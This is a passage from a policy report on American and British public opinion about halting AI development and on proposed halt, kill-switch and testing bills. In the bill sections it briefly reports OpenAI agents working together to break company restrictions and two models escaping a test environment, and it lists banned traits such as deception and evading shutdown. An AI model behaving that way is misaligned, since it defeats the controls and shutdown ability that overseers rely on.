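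When pollsters ask people to choose between speed and caution, even larger majorities choose caution. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found 72 percent in favor of slowing AI down in 2023. In a 2025 poll by Axios and Harris, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if this meant slower progress. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. These figures can't be read as a trend because each pollster offered a different choice. The Harris question in particular was likely to produce a large majority, since few people would favor rushing and making mistakes.

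### Which results can be compared

Bentley University and Gallup have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, which gives a better test of whether worry has grown. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent. A Quinnipiac poll described in Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) found a similar recent rise. In March 2026, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Both polls show Americans turning sharply against AI since 2025, but Gallup's earlier data show that this rise only returned opinion to about where it was in 2023.

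Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup's "more harm" share rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, although the national figure did not change much.

| Pair | Same question? | Change | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023, and YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Yes, word for word | 69% to 61% for a pause | Yes, and the gap shows how much results vary anyway |
| YouGov, April 2023, and Anthis and colleagues, mid-2023 | Yes, with a different survey around it | 69% to 69.1% for a pause | Yes, roughly |
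| YouGov, April 2023, and Verasight, 2025 | No: six months against "until stronger regulations" | 57–61% to 67% | Only as a sign that majorities exist in both years |
| Verasight, 2025, and Data for Progress, 2026 | No: the later one adds a ban and covers likely voters | 67% to 68% | No |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023, and Pew Research Center, 2026 | Similar, and both recorded unsure answers | 49% to 63% "too fast" | Roughly |
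| YouGov, early May 2026, and YouGov, late May 2026 | No: different answer options | 71% to 65% "too fast" | No |
| YouGov, late May 2026, and YouGov, July 2026 | Apparently | 65% to 63% "too fast" | Yes |
| Gallup, 2023 and 2026 | Yes | 40% to 39% "more harm" | Yes, but harm is not the same as pace |

Support for a pause has probably been high since 2023, with little change, though nobody has tested this by repeating the same question. It is less clear whether worry has grown, because more people now think AI is moving too fast, but about the same share expect it to do more harm than good. These results are compatible because people can notice that new models are arriving faster without changing their view of AI's overall effects.

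YouGov's most famous question would be hard to repeat today because it says people "recently" signed the letter. The version in its second poll omits that description, so it could be asked again. Repeating it would give the first direct comparison across the whole period, although the 2023 baseline of 57 percent comes from only about 330 people.

### Differences by party and other groups

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no party difference in support for a pause, even though Democrats were more supportive than others of a federal agency to regulate AI. It suggested this may have been because people imagined companies pausing voluntarily. In 2026, Data for Progress asked about a federal law and found a small party gap, with support from 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans.

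The gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether AI is moving too fast may have widened during 2026. In early May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans told YouGov that it was. The figures were 71 and 66 percent three weeks later, and 68 and 56 percent in July. By late September, the gap was 22 points in an AP-NORC poll, at 76 and 54 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide that month over the risks of AI, which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans rated as very serious.

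President Trump may be part of the reason. He has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and some Republican voters may be following him. The evidence for this is thin, because the results by party come from samples of a few hundred people and the largest gap comes from a different pollster. But a growing partisan divide would matter more for political feasibility than a small change in the national average. For now, supporters of a halt can tell Republican senators that most of their voters support one.

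Some of the other differences are larger than the party gap was in 2023. Rethink Priorities found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and that support was highest in the oldest age group. In YouGov's early May poll, 79 percent of people 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. In April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to favor a pause, but they were also more likely to oppose one, because fewer of them were unsure.

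### Opinion outside the United States

All of these figures are American. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, found broad agreement in the United States and Europe that AI needs careful management, which is a much weaker demand than a halt. Even in Bryson Gillette's American survey, slow and heavily regulated development was about ten points more popular than an immediate pause. Europeans who want careful management could be satisfied with the European Union's AI Act.

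The American majorities therefore do not show what people in Britain, the European Union or China think. A majority in China would also put less pressure on the government, because its leaders do not face competitive elections.

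## How firm the support is and whether it leads to laws

Campaigners often cite poll majorities as a reason to expect a law. For a majority to produce one, all of the following have to be true:

1. Most people favor a halt.
2. Their opinion is real and stable enough to survive a public argument.
3. They care about it enough to change their votes.
4. Legislators respond to such voters.
5. The people and institutions that can still block the law give way.

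American polls since 2023 are good evidence that most people favor a pause or a conditional moratorium, and weaker evidence that most favor an indefinite ban. The rest of the argument is harder to establish, and the doubts compound. As an illustration, if each of its five premises had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A campaign could therefore be confident of every step and still probably fail.

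### Wording and trade-offs

In 2023 surveys by Rethink Priorities and by Anthis and colleagues, more than half of respondents supported a six-month pause, even when the questions mentioned the critics' view.

Support depends much more on which alternative is offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI for policymakers and the press, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. One policy was no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal activity, and another was "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The strictest, which the Institute called a ban, would make more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research proved them safe. By this report's definitions, that is a conditional moratorium.

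| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Conditional moratorium or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Conditional moratorium or guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centers or unregulated ones | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centers or ones with guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the moratorium was 63 percent or 21 percent, depending on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the higher figure more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. That seems right, and it suggests a problem with the polls that offered only a pause or nothing. Some people may have supported the pause because they wanted any kind of government action and it was the only kind offered.

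But the 21 percent figure probably understates support for a halt. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8 percent disagreed. At least 48 percent of voters (82 + 66 − 100) therefore agreed with that statement and also preferred guardrails to the moratorium. Some of them may have agreed just because the statement sounded reasonable, as people in surveys tend to do. Others may have had a consistent view, since the statement concerns AI smarter than humans, while the moratorium would have stopped anything more powerful than the models of June 2026.

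The AI Policy Institute also described the guardrails generously, saying they would keep people from making bioweapons with AI and keep AI from escaping human control. Supporters of a halt doubt that anyone yet knows how to do this. A voter who believed the description had little reason to choose the moratorium, which offered the same safety with greater drawbacks. To find out how many voters would choose a halt if guardrails might fail, a pollster would have to mention that possibility in the question.

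In the September 2026 CBS News poll, Americans also preferred slowing AI to stopping it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This result supports Amodei's call for a slowdown more than it supports the Sanders and Casar bill.

Few of the survey questions about a pause mentioned what would probably be opponents' main argument, that China would carry on. The AI Policy Institute did mention it when asking about shared international safety standards, a much milder policy than a halt, and found 55 percent in support and 26 percent opposed. In the same survey, 71 percent supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, when the counterargument was about slower innovation and government control. The policies differ, so the China argument can't explain the whole gap, but a halt would need to keep public support against that same argument.

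### Who ran the polls

Sponsorship does not seem to explain the majorities, because organizations with no evident stake in a halt also found widespread worry. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, paid for Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey. AIMS comes from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization. Rethink Priorities is a think tank that takes no money from candidates or party committees, according to *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). The AI Policy Institute designed and ran its own survey, and CBS News and Fox News published their own polls.

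How pollsters recruit respondents may matter more than who sponsors the poll, since some use opt-in panels, which people sign up to join, and others select people at random.

| Poll | Run or commissioned by | Sample | Recruitment | More cautious or worried group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Opt-in | Oldest |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Opt-in | Oldest |
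| Fox News, by Balara, December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Random | Youngest |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | Random | Little difference |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | University of Pennsylvania | 1,320 adults | Random | Youngest |
| AP-NORC, by Labow, September 2026 | Associated Press and NORC | 2,140 adults | Random | Youngest |

Older people look more worried than younger people in the opt-in polls, including one by YouGov in which they were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. None of the random samples shows this pattern. The questions differed, so the way respondents were recruited may not be the cause. But Pew Research Center warned in 2024 that opt-in polls can be badly wrong about young adults, partly because some respondents click through without reading. If such errors explain the age pattern, the national majorities probably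 still hold, but opt-in polls are too unreliable on which age groups favor a pause to be a basis for planning a campaign.

### Whether people have settled views

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason to distrust polls on unfamiliar subjects in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people switched sides so often that their earlier answers barely predicted their later ones. Answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more switching. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and chose an answer more or less at random because an interviewer had asked.

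George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati later asked people about repealing a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion.

Christopher Achen (1975) argued against Converse that vague questions can make people with steady views look unsteady. Someone who mildly favors a policy might say yes to one reading of a question and no to another. On this account, the instability comes from the survey, and better questions would reveal the opinions people already held.

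AI polls are open to both explanations. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that its own questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", since the topic was complicated and new to most respondents. It is less new now, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 19 percent of adults felt they knew "hardly anything" about AI and another 34 percent "just some". People can also endorse drastic policies without thinking through what they mean. In 2017 the institute behind AIMS found 47 percent of American adults in favor of banning slaughterhouses, which seems inconsistent with how many of them eat meat. A pause in AI development, however, would not take away anything most people already use, so stated support for it is probably more reliable than support for banning slaughterhouses, though how much more is unclear.

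The best direct test of stability comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, then correlated their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI, which is a matter of fact rather than opinion. People's expectations about AI were therefore about as consistent as their reports of their own behavior, so they can't have been choosing answers at random.

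The correlation for support for new data centers nearby was lower, at 0.55. Opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in the same four months, and strong opposition from 31 to 44 percent. Random answering would not produce this shift, because random changes would mostly cancel out. Many people were evidently making up their minds, and more of them were deciding against data centers than for them. Even real views can change quickly, which is a concern for anyone relying on them to pass a law that might take several years.

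Annenberg did not retest a question about a halt, but there is indirect evidence that answers to such questions also reflect real opinions, because they fit with people's other beliefs. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that respondents were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried more about it, or gave higher odds of extinction within 50 years. Converse treated such links between beliefs as a sign of real opinion, and found few of them among ordinary voters.

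People who feel well informed about AI are more likely to be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac found that 50 percent of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything. But heavy users seem less worried. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of them expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. If using AI makes people more comfortable with it, support for a halt could erode as more people use it, although people who already disliked AI may have avoided using it.

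Most Americans appear to want more control over AI, and this view appears fairly stable. Support for halting development is much less settled, since it fell by more than 40 points when the AI Policy Institute offered guardrails as an alternative.

### Whether voters care enough

Political scientists use the term "salience" for how important an issue is to voters relative to other issues. If 65 percent of voters favor a pause but nearly all of them choose candidates based on the cost of living, a senator can safely ignore their support for a pause.

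In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of adults worried about AI little or not at all in everyday life. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. By early 2025, the share who worried "only a little bit" or "not at all" had fallen to 56 percent, according to Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*. Fox News found 63 percent of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The two pollsters measured slightly different things, since people may say they are very worried about AI when a pollster asks and then not think about it for the rest of the week.

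In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half gave the same importance to innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, Ortutay and Sanders reported. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with other countries, but similar shares of both parties gave human control a high priority. This looks promising for a halt, since the arguments for and against one are usually about human control and competition with China.

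However, respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to give anything up. Nearly every politician could promise to keep AI under human control, including one who thinks the way to do that is to build it before China does. The poll also compared only goals within AI policy, so it gives little evidence of whether voters would put any of them ahead of health care or prices.

On the Fox News question that Balara reported, voters did have to choose, and they preferred developing AI carefully to staying ahead of countries like China by four to one. But the question did not test support for a halt, because a country can develop AI carefully without stopping. Other polling suggests that voters still care about keeping the lead. When the AI Policy Institute asked about priorities, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage,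 while 17 percent chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Opponents would present a halt as a threat to that advantage.

Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither, according to Labow. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. Either party could still win these voters over, but until one does, people who want AI stopped have no obvious way to vote for that in a general election.

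In June 2026, nearly three-quarters of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was then. They were predicting other people's priorities as much as stating their own.

People have so far felt most strongly about data centers. Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of adults opposed having an AI data center in their community. When it offered opponents three reasons, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. These concerns are mostly local, so the opposition does not show strong support for a halt.

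### Whether legislators respond

The best-known evidence that American legislators ignore ordinary voters comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated the separate influence of middle-income people, high-income people, and organized interest groups.

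Taken alone, the views of middle-income people seemed to predict policy well. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and interest groups, the effect of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero, while the effects of the other two remained large. The political system also favored the status quo. Narrow majorities that wanted a change got it about 30 percent of the time, and even majorities of 80 percent got it only about 43 percent of the time.

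Several political scientists replied that the conclusion was too strong. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the original model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in policy outcomes.

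These replies weaken the claim that only the rich matter, but not the finding that the status quo has an advantage, which matters most for a halt. Support for a pause has mostly ranged between 51 and 69 percent. On Gilens and Page's figures, a typical proposal with that much support would have a 30 to 43 percent chance of adoption within four years. The chance for a halt is probably lower, because many of the proposals in their data were far smaller than stopping a major industry.

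Affluent Americans might also be less sympathetic to a halt. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of people in households earning over $200,000 were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29 percent in households earning under $50,000. The two groups were almost equally concerned about it, at 76 and 79 percent. So affluent people may want safety rules as much as everyone else but have more to lose from a halt.

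Public attention can help overcome these obstacles. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state laws on 39 policies. The laws matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but they followed opinion more closely on issues that got more public attention.

A popular proposal can go years without becoming law, as happened with background checks on all gun buyers in the United States. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans wanted these checks. The following April, a bipartisan amendment to extend checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate voted on neither. Congress passed a law in 2022, after another school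 shooting, but it mainly tightened checks on buyers under 21 and did not cover all private sales.

The usual explanation is that opponents of gun control cared more and were more willing to vote on that issue alone. Some of the support was also weaker than polls suggested. In 2016, after expensive campaigns on both sides, voters in Nevada approved checks on most private sales by less than one percentage point, and voters in Maine rejected a similar measure. If a proposal with about 90 percent support in polls can end up with near 50 percent of the vote, one that starts at 65 percent could easily lose. A halt to AI would be easier to pass in some ways, because AI companies have money but no large group of voters comparable to gun owners.

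Even legislators who respond to public opinion might not choose a halt. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much. But voters disagree about who should act. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In total, 61 percent chose some part of government, close to the 62 percent in the AI Policy Institute's poll who preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. A member of Congress could try to please these voters by voting for mandatory safety tests, and take credit for acting on AI, without supporting a halt.

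Polls can't show whether the remaining opponents would drop their opposition. A bill with majority support in both chambers could still fail for lack of 60 votes in the Senate, or a president who opposes slowing AI development could veto it.

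## Bills, ballot measures and lawsuits

Members of the US Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills and resolutions each two-year term, and only about 2 or 3 percent become law. A bill to halt AI therefore shows that at least one legislator is willing to sponsor a specific text, but it doesn't show that many colleagues would vote for it.

Bills are more specific than open letters, because a sponsor has to decide which systems to halt, who must comply and what would end the halt. The number of cosponsors also gives some idea of whether political support is growing. Sanders's 2013 Senate bill for single-payer health care had no cosponsors, but his 2017 version had 16. The 2017 bill never came to a vote, but supporting single-payer had clearly become safer for a Democrat.

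Not all legislators who fear advanced AI think a halt is achievable. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, wants the government to fund research on preventing AI from developing its own goals, and he consulted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the bill. His office wrote in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 "didn't happen, nor is any future pause likely".

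The table lists national bills since 2023 that would stop some AI work or let a government stop it. All appear to date from September 2025 or later, at least two and a half years after the Future of Life Institute's letter.

| Measure | Sponsors | What would stop | What starts or ends the stop | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican), with cosponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee | Release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Ends for each developer that joins federal testing | In a Senate committee |
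| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Sanders (independent); Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 14 other House Democrats | Building and upgrading of AI data centers | Ends when Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and power costs | In committee in both chambers |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Operation of a dangerous model | Starts with a government order | Introduced in the House |
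| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The ban has no end; the rest ends when a new department has rules | Text published, with no bill number reported |
| Human Control Over AI Act, September 2026 | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Self-improving AI | Ends when federal safeguards exist | Planned |
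| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK), September 2026 | Alex Sobel (Labour) | AI able to override the authorities | No end | Introduced |

The American bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, and the number of cosponsors they attract will be a better test of support than anything in 2026.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

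Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their 3 September summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as capable as a person. Under the early wording, a prosecutor could have argued that a product already on the market was illegal superintelligence.

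The text they unveiled on 23 September is narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must now beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This is close to the usual meaning of "superintelligence", though "most" is a lower bar than "nearly all". The definition would also be hard to apply because there is no agreed list of domains. A model could be far better than any mathematician at mathematics and still worse than a child at folding laundry, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give each skill.

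A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No one can test this directly, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or evading shutdown.

Casar highlighted a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify one's own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new department to watch for. Banning every system with one of these traits would be much stricter than requiring the department to monitor them.

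In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. He has a point, since in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argued for the bill by citing AI agents at OpenAI that had worked together to break the company's restrictions. If deception alone makes a system illegal, the bill would ban much existing AI along with any future superintelligence. Its sponsors could fix this by setting a level of ability at which each trait becomes unacceptable.

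The bill would also immediately stop work on "advanced" systems, which Stan says its summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4. The 2023 letter would have let companies keep training models up to GPT-4's level, so the bill is stricter, and computing power has become cheaper since then. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. Reaching the threshold would take

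10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours,

which would cost about $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Many companies can afford this, so the stop would affect far more than the handful of developers the letter was aimed at. Casar was still right to tell reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, since many useful systems need much less training.

This conditional moratorium would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security began full operations about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. The president could end the moratorium sooner by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

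After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and work with the State Department on international agreements to ban it.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves the company. A rich company would find it hard to treat penalties this severe as a cost of doing business. The severity also makes the vague definitions a bigger problem, because an engineer would need to know before starting a project whether it was a crime.

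Reports differ on whether the two lawmakers have formally introduced the bill. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" on 3 September. Stan wrote that they introduced it on 23 September, but Roll Call described it as "as-yet unnumbered" that day. Congress assigns a number when a member introduces a bill, and no number or further cosponsor seems to have been reported since. The safest description is a published draft with two backers, which reaches step 3 of the scale only if that step is interpreted loosely.

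Even some allies had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Opponents focused on what the country would lose. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), citing medical research and lower costs for families. This argument is stronger against the broad stop on development than against the ban on superintelligence, since researchers could still use existing models to look for new drugs.

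The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, in a story Fortune published as *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026). The bill's name may not help either, since people who follow the White House's usage could read it as a ban on everything from chatbots to spam filters.

### Other proposals in Congress

Under Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, nobody could develop self-improving AI before the federal government had safeguards in place, and violators would face criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). This conditional moratorium targets recursive self-improvement, the danger that Anthropic raised in June 2026. Self-improving AI is hard to define, however. Leading companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a broad definition would outlaw their normal working methods,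 while a narrow one would let them continue by keeping a person nominally in charge.

A reported five-year moratorium on AI that builds AI, from June 2026, should not count as a bill, because no sponsor or bill number has turned up. The story seems to come from a column by Forbes contributor Lance Eliot, the only source listed in PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems*. The "Limits to AI Act", which Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presented in November, also appears to have no legislator behind it.

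Representatives Lieu and Moran, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers to be able to cut off users' access to a model and shut it down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), describes a range of possible orders, from limits on a model's capabilities to a full shutdown.

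The bill would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The $100 million figure is about seven times the rough cost of reaching the Sanders and Casar threshold, so the bill would cover far fewer companies. A company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year.

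An order would apply to a particular dangerous system, not to development across the industry. The act is therefore closer to a mechanism for pausing AI than to a pause itself. The mechanism is also incomplete, because it includes no way to check on other countries. These limits probably explain the act's wider appeal. Steinhauser's group supports it, as does ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, presented it as a way to speed AI up, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast".

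Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, written with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit to federal testing. According to CongressDocket, it covers AI trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. According to the text on Congress.wiki, anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

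The bill falls short of a halt because a developer could lift the bar on deployment by cooperating, and could train new models throughout. Hawley described it as "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Even so, it has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. Only one of the committee's 28 members was a cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A prohibition is unlikely to get a committee vote soon if a bipartisan testing requirement can't get one in a year.

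George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed an even milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would have federal evaluators track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and let them ask companies how much work happens without human review. Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presents the bill as a response to the AI employees who asked the government for tools to slow development. The bill would not stop any development itself, but a government would need this kind of information before it could enforce Khanna's ban.

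Anthropic has made two separate proposals for legislation. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill from the company. Under the draft, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would have overridden state laws. Blocking one model after a court hearing does not meet any definition of a halt used here.

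Amodei's later proposal comes closer. On 30 November he called for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. The faster the new model worked compared with its predecessor, the more the wait would slow development, because researchers could presumably keep using the older model in the meantime.

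Stricter proposals tend to have less Republican support. Bills to test, monitor or shut down particular systems have sponsors from both parties, while only Democrats and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, have sponsored bills to stop whole classes of development. There are few bills in either group, so a single Republican sponsor for a ban would break the pattern. It would also be one of the clearest signs of progress for supporters of a halt.

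### The British bill

Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI wrote it and is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers the British and American bills together, but the bills define the danger differently. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the British bill concerns AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities.

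Sobel's definition depends on whether people could keep control, so applying it would not require comparing an AI's intelligence with a human's. It would not cover a system that was brilliant at chemistry but easy to switch off. It might cover a fairly unintelligent program that was very good at disabling government networks, which most people would not call superintelligence.

The bill would also restrict precursors and create criminal offenses with large fines or prison terms. It would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Without one, a British law would do little to stop superintelligence, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception, but its parent company could move the work abroad.

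Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one that does not come from the government. Such bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually need the government's backing. Fewer people and institutions can block a bill in Britain than in the United States, so this one would move quickly if ministers adopted it, but they have shown little sign of intending to. Like the American ban, it is at step 3.

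### State safety laws

Proposals to halt AI development have stalled, but states have enacted laws that let it continue and require companies to disclose more about its risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

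Legislators in California and New York passed stronger bills that would have barred companies from releasing some models on safety grounds, but neither governor accepted that restriction. California's 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar bar on release in the RAISE Act, but the changes that Hochul negotiated removed it.

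These laws compete with a halt because they give politicians an easier way to respond to public worry, without telling employers in their states to stop work. Two governors took this approach in September 2026, as several possible presidential candidates released AI plans. Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan for regulation, Fortune reported.

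Congress may replace some of the state laws with a national version. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) called it a major step toward a bill that could pass both chambers, although the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the draft would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, and define a role for independent organizations that verify developers' safety work.

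Safety laws could still help bring about a halt later. Incident reports might persuade legislators that the danger is serious, and officials who know what companies are training would find it easier to enforce one.

### Data centers

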